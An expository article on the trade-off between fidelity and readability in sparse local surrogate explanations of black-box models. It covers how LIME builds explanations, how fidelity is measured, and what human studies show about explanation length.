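# The trade-off between fidelity and readability in sparse local explanations of black-box models

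## What a sparse local surrogate explanation is

A sparse local surrogate explanation is a short list of weighted features that approximately accounts for one output of a machine-learning model. To produce it, software fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to the complex model's outputs on inputs similar to the one that produced that output. The surrogate is usually a linear model with a handful of terms. "Local" means that it only has to match the complex model near that one input. "Sparse" means that nearly all features get a weight of zero, so that a person can read the rest.

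The complex model is a black box, a model whose computation a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because a company keeps it secret. A surrogate can be used in both cases because it needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model is trained.

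People who receive an unfavorable prediction have reason to want more than the output. Rudin mentions people incorrectly denied parole, and a prisoner who knows which entries in the file affected the decision can at least check them. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives an example of a short explanation, in which a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8% and the explanation is limited to two terms. The applicant's low ratio of debt to income subtracts 3 percentage points and the short credit history adds 11, which gives the rate of 8%.

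Anyone can read that in a few seconds. But the model may also use income or years in employment, which a list of two leaves out. Koriche and colleagues also code a condition as +1 when the applicant meets it and −1 otherwise. For an applicant with the same debt ratio and a long credit history, the same weights therefore give −3 − 11 = −14%, which would mean the bank pays the borrower. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a surrogate can be exact at the input it explains and far off at a nearby one.

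### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model that accepts queries. LIME assumes that a simple model is much more likely to match a complicated one in a small region than everywhere. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), an article for lay readers by the same researchers, gives the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Three symptoms may describe the model's behaviour well for similar patients, but probably not for all patients.

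LIME first rewrites the input as a set of interpretable components, each either present or absent. In a text, the components are the distinct words. In an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default method in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each numerical column into four bins that hold equal shares of the data, and a component is present when a value falls in the same bin as the value in the input being explained. Each weight then applies to a statement such as "feature 3 is between 1.5 and 7.8". The black box need not use these components. For example, a text classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, and the explanation will still be about words.

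The software then makes altered copies of the input, called perturbations, by switching off components at random. An introductory blog post of April 2016, titled *LIME*, gives "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie" as perturbations of "I hate this movie". *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the software chooses which words to remove. For a text with *d* distinct words, it draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, all equally likely, then picks *s* words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. The average perturbation loses about half the text's vocabulary, so it is not very close to the original. In an image, a switched-off patch turns grey. In a table, the software draws a new bin for each column and then a value inside that bin. It treats the columns independently, so a perturbation can combine values that rarely or never occur together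 in real data.

The software sends each perturbation to the black box and records the output. For a classifier, this is normally the probability of one class, and a problem with several classes gets a separate explanation for each. The default for texts and tables is 5,000 perturbations. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest (a model that averages decision trees, here 1,000 of them) and around ten minutes to explain one from Inception, Google's image-recognition network.

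**Proximity weights.** Perturbations close to the original should count for more in the fit. Each one gets the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the explained input, z the perturbation, D a measure of the distance between them, and σ the bandwidth, which fixes how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on the share of words deleted. At the default bandwidth their version of the formula gives about 0.98 to a copy that has lost a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 to one that has lost half, and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and other choices can change the explanation.

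**Selection and fit.** The sparsity budget K limits the length of the explanation by capping the number of components that may have a non-zero weight. Finding the best K components exactly would in principle mean comparing every possible set, about 1.2 billion of them for a text of 100 distinct words and K = 6. LIME instead uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. With a heavy enough penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty is reduced, components enter the model a few at a time, and LIME uses this order to select K of them. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected components, LIME then refits them without it, using weighted least squares, which minimises the weighted squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues call this two-step procedure K-Lasso.

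The released LIME package departs from this recipe. According to its documentation, by default it adds components one by one for K up to 6, and for larger K it fits all components at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso path is an option. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, though Mardaoui and Garreau find that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words. The selection rule may matter more, since two rules can pick different words for the same K.

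### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues state the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and x is the input being explained. G is a family of models whose form is simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one member of G. L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood that πₓ defines, and Ω measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest, and that g is the explanation, ξ(x).

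For sparse linear explanations, g(z′) = w · z′. The vector z′ is the perturbation written as ones and zeros, one per component, and w holds the weights, so g simply adds up the weights of the components that are present. (The software also fits a constant term.) The loss is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over all the perturbations. Each term is the squared gap between the black box's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the proximity weight. The complexity term is a plain rule:

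Ω(g) = 0 if at most K entries of w are non-zero, and ∞ otherwise

Because the penalty is infinite, the formula can't trade fidelity against brevity. With K = 6, a seventh word is excluded however much error it would remove, and a five-word explanation scores no better for being shorter. The user sets the trade-off by choosing K before the formula is run.

Using a straight sum for g also makes the explanation easier to read. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that f is a probability, while a linear g can return values below 0 or above 1. One could fit the log-odds instead, or squeeze g's output into the right range, but the weights would then be harder to read because they would no longer correspond to changes in the predicted probability.

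### What the reader sees

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to internet discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME's output for a single message is a small bar chart of words and their weights, coloured by the class each word favours, next to the message with the same words highlighted.

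The words in the chart included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which has anything to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the collection. When tested on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. A reader could spot the problem from the few words in the chart, but not from the classifier's 94% accuracy figure.

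The weights also estimate how much the model's predicted probability would change if words were deleted. The blog post *LIME* demonstrates this on a random forest trained on the same two classes. The forest gives one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. In the six-word explanation, "Host" has a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP", another word from the message header, has a weight of 0.12. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the post the forest's output does fall to about that. This check is fair and easy to run, but it covers only one of a great many perturbations.

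A large weight on "Posting" in such a chart describes the classifier. A person had to know that the word is irrelevant to atheism to see the weight as a reason for distrust.

### Gradients and SHAP

Other methods also give each feature a weight for a single prediction. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient of the predicted probability at the explained input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), sets each feature's weight to its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. The weights therefore sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

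SHAP is closely related to LIME. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's regression yields SHAP values if one changes the proximity weights and sets the complexity penalty Ω to zero. Setting Ω to zero removes the sparsity budget, which gradients also lack. SHAP and gradients can therefore give every feature a weight, and anyone who wants a short list has to drop features afterwards.

### The trade-off in the 2016 paper

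Ribeiro and colleagues set out their objective under the heading "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off", and write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. They name two more limits. First, the chosen components cannot express some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can convey that. Second, if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the explained input, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation. They suggested estimating the fit on the perturbations and showing it to the user. The LIME package returns such an estimate, the surrogate's R² (the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that it reproduces), along with the surrogate's own output for the explained input.

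"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives little guidance on how to choose K, the maximum number of terms in an explanation. It describes Ω as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", so it uses the number of terms as a proxy for how easily a reader can understand the explanation. It notes that K could be as large as the user can handle, or vary between inputs, but keeps K constant and leaves other values to future work. In the paper's experiments, K was 10 with simulated users and 6 when people had to choose between two classifiers. The LIME package sets K to 10 by default for tables and 100,000 for images, which is effectively no limit. For images, the display function then shows five patches by default. The surrogate also gave weights to all the other patches, so the displayed explanation leaves out part of the fitted model.

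Later work has mostly changed other parts of the method. *ABLE* (2025) mentions GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants that try to improve the sampling. Koriche and colleagues still let the user set the budget, but add a requirement that LIME lacks, called anchoring, under which the surrogate must exactly match the black box's output at the explained input. In their tests, LIME stayed within the budget but systematically failed to match that output. It still sometimes had a lower average error over the neighbourhood than the anchored surrogates, because a surrogate that doesn't have to match exactly at one point can fit the others more closely.

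## Fidelity as agreement with the model on chosen inputs

How well a surrogate matches the black box can be judged only on a specified set of inputs, because one surrogate can be closer to the black box at the explained input while another is closer on average over nearby inputs.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, write the usual definition as an expected squared error:

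D(g, f) = E[(g(z) − f(z))²], with z drawn from μ

Here μ is the distribution of inputs on which one wants to compare the surrogate g with the black box f. In practice, one draws a few thousand inputs from μ, runs both models on each, and averages the squared differences between their outputs.

D is zero when the two models match on every input μ can produce, so lower is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local surrogates into a few, calls this quantity fidelity and notes that "somewhat paradoxically, lower fidelity is better". *ABLE* reports R², for which higher is better. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) calls D a fidelity loss, which makes the direction clear.

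### Squared error, R² and differing labels

R² compares the squared error with how much the black box's own outputs vary over μ:

R² = 1 − D(g, f) / Var(f)

An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly. As Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) point out in *S-LIME*, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the best constant, and a negative value means that it does worse. R² has no lower limit. LIME weights its perturbations by proximity, and Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give a version of R² that uses the same weights in the error, the variance and the mean.

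For classifiers, one can also measure the share of inputs on which the two models give different labels. Koriche and colleagues treat this share as a special case of squared error. If both models return −1 or +1, each disagreement has a squared error of 4, so the share of differing labels is a quarter of the mean squared error.

The three measures can disagree badly. Suppose a classifier says "yes" above a probability of 0.5, and take three invented cases with four perturbations each:

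| Case | Black box | Surrogate | Mean squared error | R² | Differing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.001 | −3 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 0.05, 0.35, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.15, 0.55, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.78 | 2 of 4 |

Case A has by far the smallest squared error, but only because the black box's output hardly changes there, and the surrogate predicts the change in the wrong direction. In case B, the surrogate gets every label right without using any features. The surrogate in case C has the same squared error as the one in B and gets half the labels wrong, but it is the only one of the three from which a reader can learn much about what makes the output rise and fall.

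*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) raises two objections to scoring fidelity by whether labels match. Outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full disagreement, and the classes are imbalanced because most inputs near the explained one usually fall in the same class. The paper instead proposes averaging the absolute difference between the probabilities given by the explanation and the model.

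### Fitting inputs and judging inputs

The distribution of perturbations used to fit an explanation can differ from the distribution used to evaluate it. Using the same distribution for both creates two different problems.

The smaller problem is measuring fidelity on the same sample used to fit the surrogate, which overstates the surrogate's fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating LIME's faithfulness this way. *ABLE* avoids the problem by splitting its neighbourhood points into a fitting set and an evaluation set. The overstatement seems to be slight when explanations are short and there are many perturbations. Koriche and colleagues fitted five-term surrogates on 5,000 perturbations for 16 data sets with up to 1,652 features. The average error on fresh perturbations never differed from the average error on the fitted ones by more than 0.005.

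Fresh perturbations from the distribution used to fit a surrogate only test it on more of the same kind of input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, therefore fitted LIME in the usual way but tested it on points drawn uniformly from a ball around the explained input, with a radius they chose. The data formed two interlocking half-moons, and the black box was a random forest. For the three inputs they examined, the surrogate agreed with the forest much less in small balls than in large ones. They attribute this to LIME sampling from the whole data set and to its default proximity weights, which do too little to stop broad trends from obscuring local ones.

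Plumb and colleagues also use two distributions. They train models with a penalty for being hard to approximate locally, which they compute on noise with a spread of 0.5, but they evaluate the explanations on noise with a spread of 0.1.

The right distribution of inputs for judging fidelity depends on the purpose of the explanation. In Burger's example, an explanation of how a model treats plausible records may need a different distribution from an explanation of what would happen under hypothetical changes. Anyone who reports a fidelity score should therefore also report the inputs used to compute it.

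### How an average hides error near the explained input

If the judging inputs are split into regions, the overall error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by each region's share of the inputs. A region with few inputs can have a large error and barely affect the average.

Burger measured this on half-moon data, with a small neural network as the black box. Burger picked 50 points where the network's output was between 0.49 and 0.51, drew 3,000 perturbations around each with Gaussian noise, and fitted a logistic surrogate to the network's decisions. The surrogate was then tested on another 4,500 perturbations from the same distribution.

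| Distance from explained input | Share of test inputs | Mean squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 and above | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The error near the explained input is twice the overall figure. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's output differed from the network's probability by 0.19 on average. The network's probability there was about 0.5, so a typical surrogate would have given about 0.31 or 0.69. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

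The last column is Burger's own measure. It compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r that the evaluator has to name:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A score of 1 is an exact match, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse than the reference. In this experiment r was a constant, the network's average output over the fitting perturbations, so the overall score is close to an ordinary R². Within a region the two differ because the score still uses the average for the whole neighbourhood, while R² would use the region's own average, which is harder to beat. The R² of the inner region can therefore be at most 0.258.

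A low R² near a point is sometimes harmless, because the model may barely vary there, as in case A above. Here, however, the raw error also rose, so the low R² reflects a worse fit.

The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to ordinary use of LIME, because Burger chose points on the decision boundary, where a half-moon is hardest to approximate with a straight line, and fitted the surrogates without proximity weights. The weighting problem is general, though, and is most severe for the explained input itself. The chance of drawing exactly that input is zero under continuous noise and small with yes-or-no features. At one of the settings Koriche and colleagues use, each feature flips with probability 0.27, so with 20 features only about 0.2% of perturbations are identical to the original. A surrogate that is off by 0.5 at the explained input would therefore add only about 0.0005 to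 its mean squared error, too little to notice.

### Impossible perturbations

A fidelity score also measures agreement on any unrealistic inputs the perturbation procedure produces. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical columns (age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours) in 250 records from the US census data set Adult, generating 5,000 perturbations per record. Of these perturbations, 72.9% were physically impossible, and most of the impossible ones had a negative capital gain or loss. When a person has no capital gains or losses, the noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of perturbations.

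Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

On a different selection of columns (age, working hours and four categorical ones), LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of cases, so 73% is not a failure rate for LIME. However, a detector of unusual records still flagged 35.9% of the sampler's perturbations, compared with 10.1% of real records that Burger had held back.

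A black box will return an output even for a person with a capital loss of minus $500, and the surrogate has to fit that output. As Burger notes, this doesn't by itself make the surrogate inaccurate. Someone testing a model's robustness may also want odd inputs. But a person who wants to know how the model treats people like them gets a fidelity score that partly reflects people who can't exist.

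One remedy is to judge surrogates on real records. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) defines a "mirrored" fidelity, which measures how well surrogates built for nearby points match the model at an input drawn from the real data. Ordinary fidelity measures how well the surrogate built for a real input matches the model at nearby points.

### Fidelity and accuracy about the world

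The definition of D does not involve true outcomes, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces the black box's errors.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far apart fidelity and accuracy can be. Eshbaugh trained neural networks on regression problems and fitted a linear surrogate to each network's outputs over the whole data set. The linearity score λ(f) is the R² of that surrogate against the network, by the formula given above. On data about medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, which most people would call high fidelity. Against the actual costs, the results were:

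| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

In Eshbaugh's reading, the surrogate leaves out the part of the network's behaviour that gives the network its advantage over linear regression. That explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than linear regression. If both linear models are least-squares fits on the same inputs, losing the non-linear part would only reduce the surrogate's performance to that of the regression. To do worse than the regression, the surrogate must also reproduce errors of the network that follow a linear pattern.

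In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range. In that range, the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network did, with a typical error of about 0.72 against 0.52. In the top tenth of incomes, the surrogate predicted them better, with a typical error of about 0.84 against 0.93. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it could not be used to tell which of the two predicted prices better.

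These surrogates cover whole data sets rather than neighbourhoods, so the figures are not evidence about LIME in particular. The distinction still applies to local surrogates. For example, LIME's weight on "Posting" was a fact about the newsgroup classifier, not about atheism.

### Fidelity and the features the model uses

Two surrogates can match the same outputs with different features. If two features have the same value on every input that μ can produce, a surrogate that puts a weight of 0.3 on the first and one that puts 0.3 on the second return identical outputs and have identical D, whichever feature the black box uses. Exact agreement therefore doesn't establish that a surrogate is faithful to the black box's computation. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes relies on such a case, in which a surrogate matches a recidivism model's outputs using different features.

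The term "fidelity" is ambiguous. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) says an explanation has high fidelity when the features it marks as important are important to the model. Gaudel and colleagues use the term both for this property and for matching the model's outputs, but they measure the two separately. They use R² for the outputs and, where the important features are known, precision and recall for the features.

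Burger's third experiment shows how loosely the two can be connected in practice. The black box was a random forest trained on six columns of the census data, and Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain 250 of its predictions. Only the perturbations varied. One set consisted of resampled real records, and for others Burger shuffled each column separately, which breaks the links between features. Burger always tested the surrogate on the 50 nearest real records that neither it nor the forest had used.

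Shuffling every column changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of explanations. Part of that is sampling noise, because drawing a second set of real records changed it in 8.0%. So for perhaps one person in eight, beyond sampling noise, the top-ranked feature depended on whether the columns were shuffled. The fidelity score did not reflect this difference, as the mean squared disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout.

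LIME's own sampler did raise disagreement, to 0.0172, and the top feature differed from the one obtained with real records in 90% of cases. Because that sampler differs from the others in several ways, Burger doesn't attribute the change to any single difference.

The two rankings can both be valid. Where a model is curved or contains interactions, a straight-line fit depends on which inputs it averages over, and several fits can be about equally good.

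### Perfect fidelity without content, and anchoring

One could instead judge the surrogate only at the explained input, since that is the case the reader cares about. Plumb and colleagues call this point fidelity, which is D with all of μ placed on that input. They report it because earlier work had used it, but they note the criticism that it can mislead, as it doesn't test whether the explanation carries over to any other input.

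Perfect point fidelity is too easy to achieve. If the model outputs 0.83, a surrogate that returns 0.83 for every input matches it exactly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, make the same point about if-then rules used as explanations. A rule that only the explained example satisfies is perfectly precise "yet useless". They ask for coverage as well as precision, meaning that the rule should apply to a fair number of other inputs. They also concede that LIME doesn't show where an explanation applies, so even a locally faithful one is hard to use on other inputs.

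Anchoring keeps the point test but makes it a condition that a surrogate has to meet before anyone compares averages. For a linear surrogate with weights w, the condition is

w · x = f(x)

at the explained input x. Lundberg and Lee had already required this of SHAP values under the name "local accuracy". Koriche and colleagues measured how far LIME falls short of it. With K = 5, LIME missed the black box's output in all 160 of their tasks. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on one data set to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks it exceeded 1, which is enough to put the surrogate on the side of the wrong class. The classifiers in these tests returned bare labels, which a linear model can hardly reproduce, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be for probabilities. In Burger's census experiment, where LIME did explain probabilities, it missed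 by 0.09 on average.

Results on a credit-approval data set suggest that a better average error does not make up for a small miss at one point. LIME and the best anchored surrogate had almost the same mean error over the neighbourhood, 0.108 and 0.107. Koriche and colleagues then looked only at inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the explained input, which are the cases a reader would take the explanation to cover. Among these, the black box gave a different label 4.3% of the time for LIME and 0.7% for the anchored surrogate. Those two figures are rough because each data set had only ten explained inputs, but LIME did worse on this measure on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other.

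Anchoring still doesn't guarantee agreement with the model on any other input. The constant "0.83" is anchored, and so is the two-term explanation of the 8% loan rate, which is badly wrong for an applicant with a long credit history.

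## How short an explanation has to be, for people and in law

Limiting an explanation to K terms makes sense only if people can do more with a shorter one. Researchers have tested this by measuring how quickly and correctly people answer questions about a model, collecting ratings, and asking which of two explanations people prefer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) from utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision). Sun also warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match how the model reached its output.

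The number of terms measures none of this directly, but software can count terms without input from people. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for a limit using an extreme case. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, they say, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even if every weight can be inspected. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 4 terms and 12. They add that what people can understand depends on the audience. Machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while lay readers may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

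### The argument from memory limits

The usual argument for a small K comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Koriche and colleagues justify a sparsity budget using this figure and later estimates that people can process only four or five interacting variables.

Neither figure translates directly into a number of terms. One of Miller's items can hold several pieces of information. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A loan officer may treat income, savings and debts as one item, while an applicant treats them as three. Miller's limit also concerns what people can hold in mind, whereas readers can look back at a written explanation. The lower limit of four or five applies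 to variables that have to be considered together. In a linear surrogate, each weight has the same meaning whatever values the other features take, so a reader can consider the terms one at a time. The limit seems more relevant to explanations that contain interactions.

Lage and colleagues conclude that only experiments with explanations can settle how sparse or how long an explanation should be. In one such experiment, the number of concepts people would tolerate, the number they preferred and the number they could use well were apparently quite different. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues argued for a strict upper limit of 32 concepts per explanation, that the largest group of their participants preferred fewer than 16, and that accuracy was highest with at most 8.

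### LIME's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people when they introduced LIME. In one, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had to pick the better of two newsgroup classifiers. The first was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers had trained the second after removing many of the words that would not generalise. The second was about 5 percentage points less accurate on held-back messages, but about 12 points more accurate on the web pages about atheism and Christianity.

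The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations for six messages side by side, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tested four versions of the experiment with 100 people each, combining two ways of making explanations (LIME and a simpler method that removes words one at a time) with two ways of picking messages (at random, or so that together they cover the important words). People were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. Selecting the messages to cover the important words helped greatly, and people did best when those messages were explained with LIME.

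In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Each worker looked at ten explanations of ten words each. Ten people did the first round, and the researchers retrained one classifier for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of those classifiers, and the process continued for three rounds in total. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and after less than 11 minutes of work per classifier, accuracy on the web pages was much higher. With well-chosen messages, the workers removed about 200 words over the three rounds leading to each final classifier, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those.

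In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of each image that mattered to the prediction.

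| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, though some of it may come from seeing the same ten pictures twice, as no group saw them again without explanations. Anyone would also recognise the flaw once it was highlighted. More importantly for the choice of K, none of the three experiments compared explanations of different lengths. They are good evidence that people can use a list of six or ten words, but they don't show that people would have done worse with twenty.

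### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage and colleagues varied the length of their explanations, which were decision sets, or lists of rules such as "if it is sunny and the alien is calm, then vegetables or grains". They wrote the rules by hand and made the questions about aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One version was about recommending meals and the other about prescribing medicines. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would change the outcome.

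The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who had passed the practice questions and didn't take excessively long. They varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5), the number of newly introduced concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the same input conditions recurred. Their regressions give the extra seconds that each addition costs a reader who answers correctly:

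| Addition to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more output term per line | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both versions. The effects of lines and output terms were statistically significant in only one version, and the effect of repetition in neither. Contrary to what Lage and colleagues had expected, readers were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time instead of giving the concept a name, even though this made the lines longer.

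None of these changes had a significant effect on how often participants answered correctly. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy first, so harder explanations slowed them down instead of making them less accurate. Koriche and colleagues cite the study in support of concise explanations. It does support them for readers in a hurry, but it provides no evidence that someone with a few minutes to spare would understand a ten-line explanation less well than a two-line one.

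The result for new concepts matters to anyone who merges features to keep an explanation within a length limit. Replacing income, savings, debts and years in employment with a single "financial stability" score removes three terms, but the reader then has to learn what the score means. A shorter list of this kind could easily take longer to read, though the times measured with decision sets won't carry over exactly to lists of weights.

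### Two features against eight

In four experiments with 3,800 participants, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of the number of features in a model. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Half of those who had help from a linear model got one that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other half got one that used eight. Within each half, some people saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' predictions were the same after rounding, so only the presentation of the model differed.

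The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight coefficients guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. A model's own coefficients explain it with perfect fidelity, so this result shows the effect of length separately from any loss of fidelity.

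Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature model made estimates that were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. On average, people would have done better by accepting the model's figure.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 per bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels gave the same results.

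Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout, and their later experiments fit that idea. When people made their own estimates before learning of any model, those who saw coefficients corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between clear and opaque models almost disappeared. But the reported effect is an average over the two- and eight-feature models, so it doesn't show that limiting an explanation to two terms avoids the problem.

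Explanations did help people notice a fault in the husky experiment, but that fault was of a different kind. Using snow to recognise a wolf is wrong in general, and a highlighted patch of snow makes that obvious. A high price per bathroom is reasonable for most apartments and fails only for unusual ones, so a reader has to look at the apartment to notice the error. A short list of weights directs attention to the model, which helps only if the mistake is visible in the model.

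### Predicting a model's behaviour from an explanation

The apartment experiments used inherently simple models, whereas Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of neural networks, including five-term LIME explanations. They measured simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on inputs for which the explanation doesn't give the answer away. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. They first predicted the network's outputs without explanations, then predicted them again for the same inputs, either with explanations available or just after studying them. Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that the true answer would match the network's output only half the time.

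On census records, where the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On film reviews the gain was 1 point, with an interval of almost 10 points either way. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy on either kind of data when the tests were combined. Participants rated one of them, which showed four kinds of explanation together, among the best, but its effect on accuracy was indistinguishable from zero.

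A short explanation can be easy to read but give the reader almost no idea of what would change the output. For example, the network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91. In the altered version, three of those five words were different, and the network's label changed to negative, which nobody could have expected from weights so small. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

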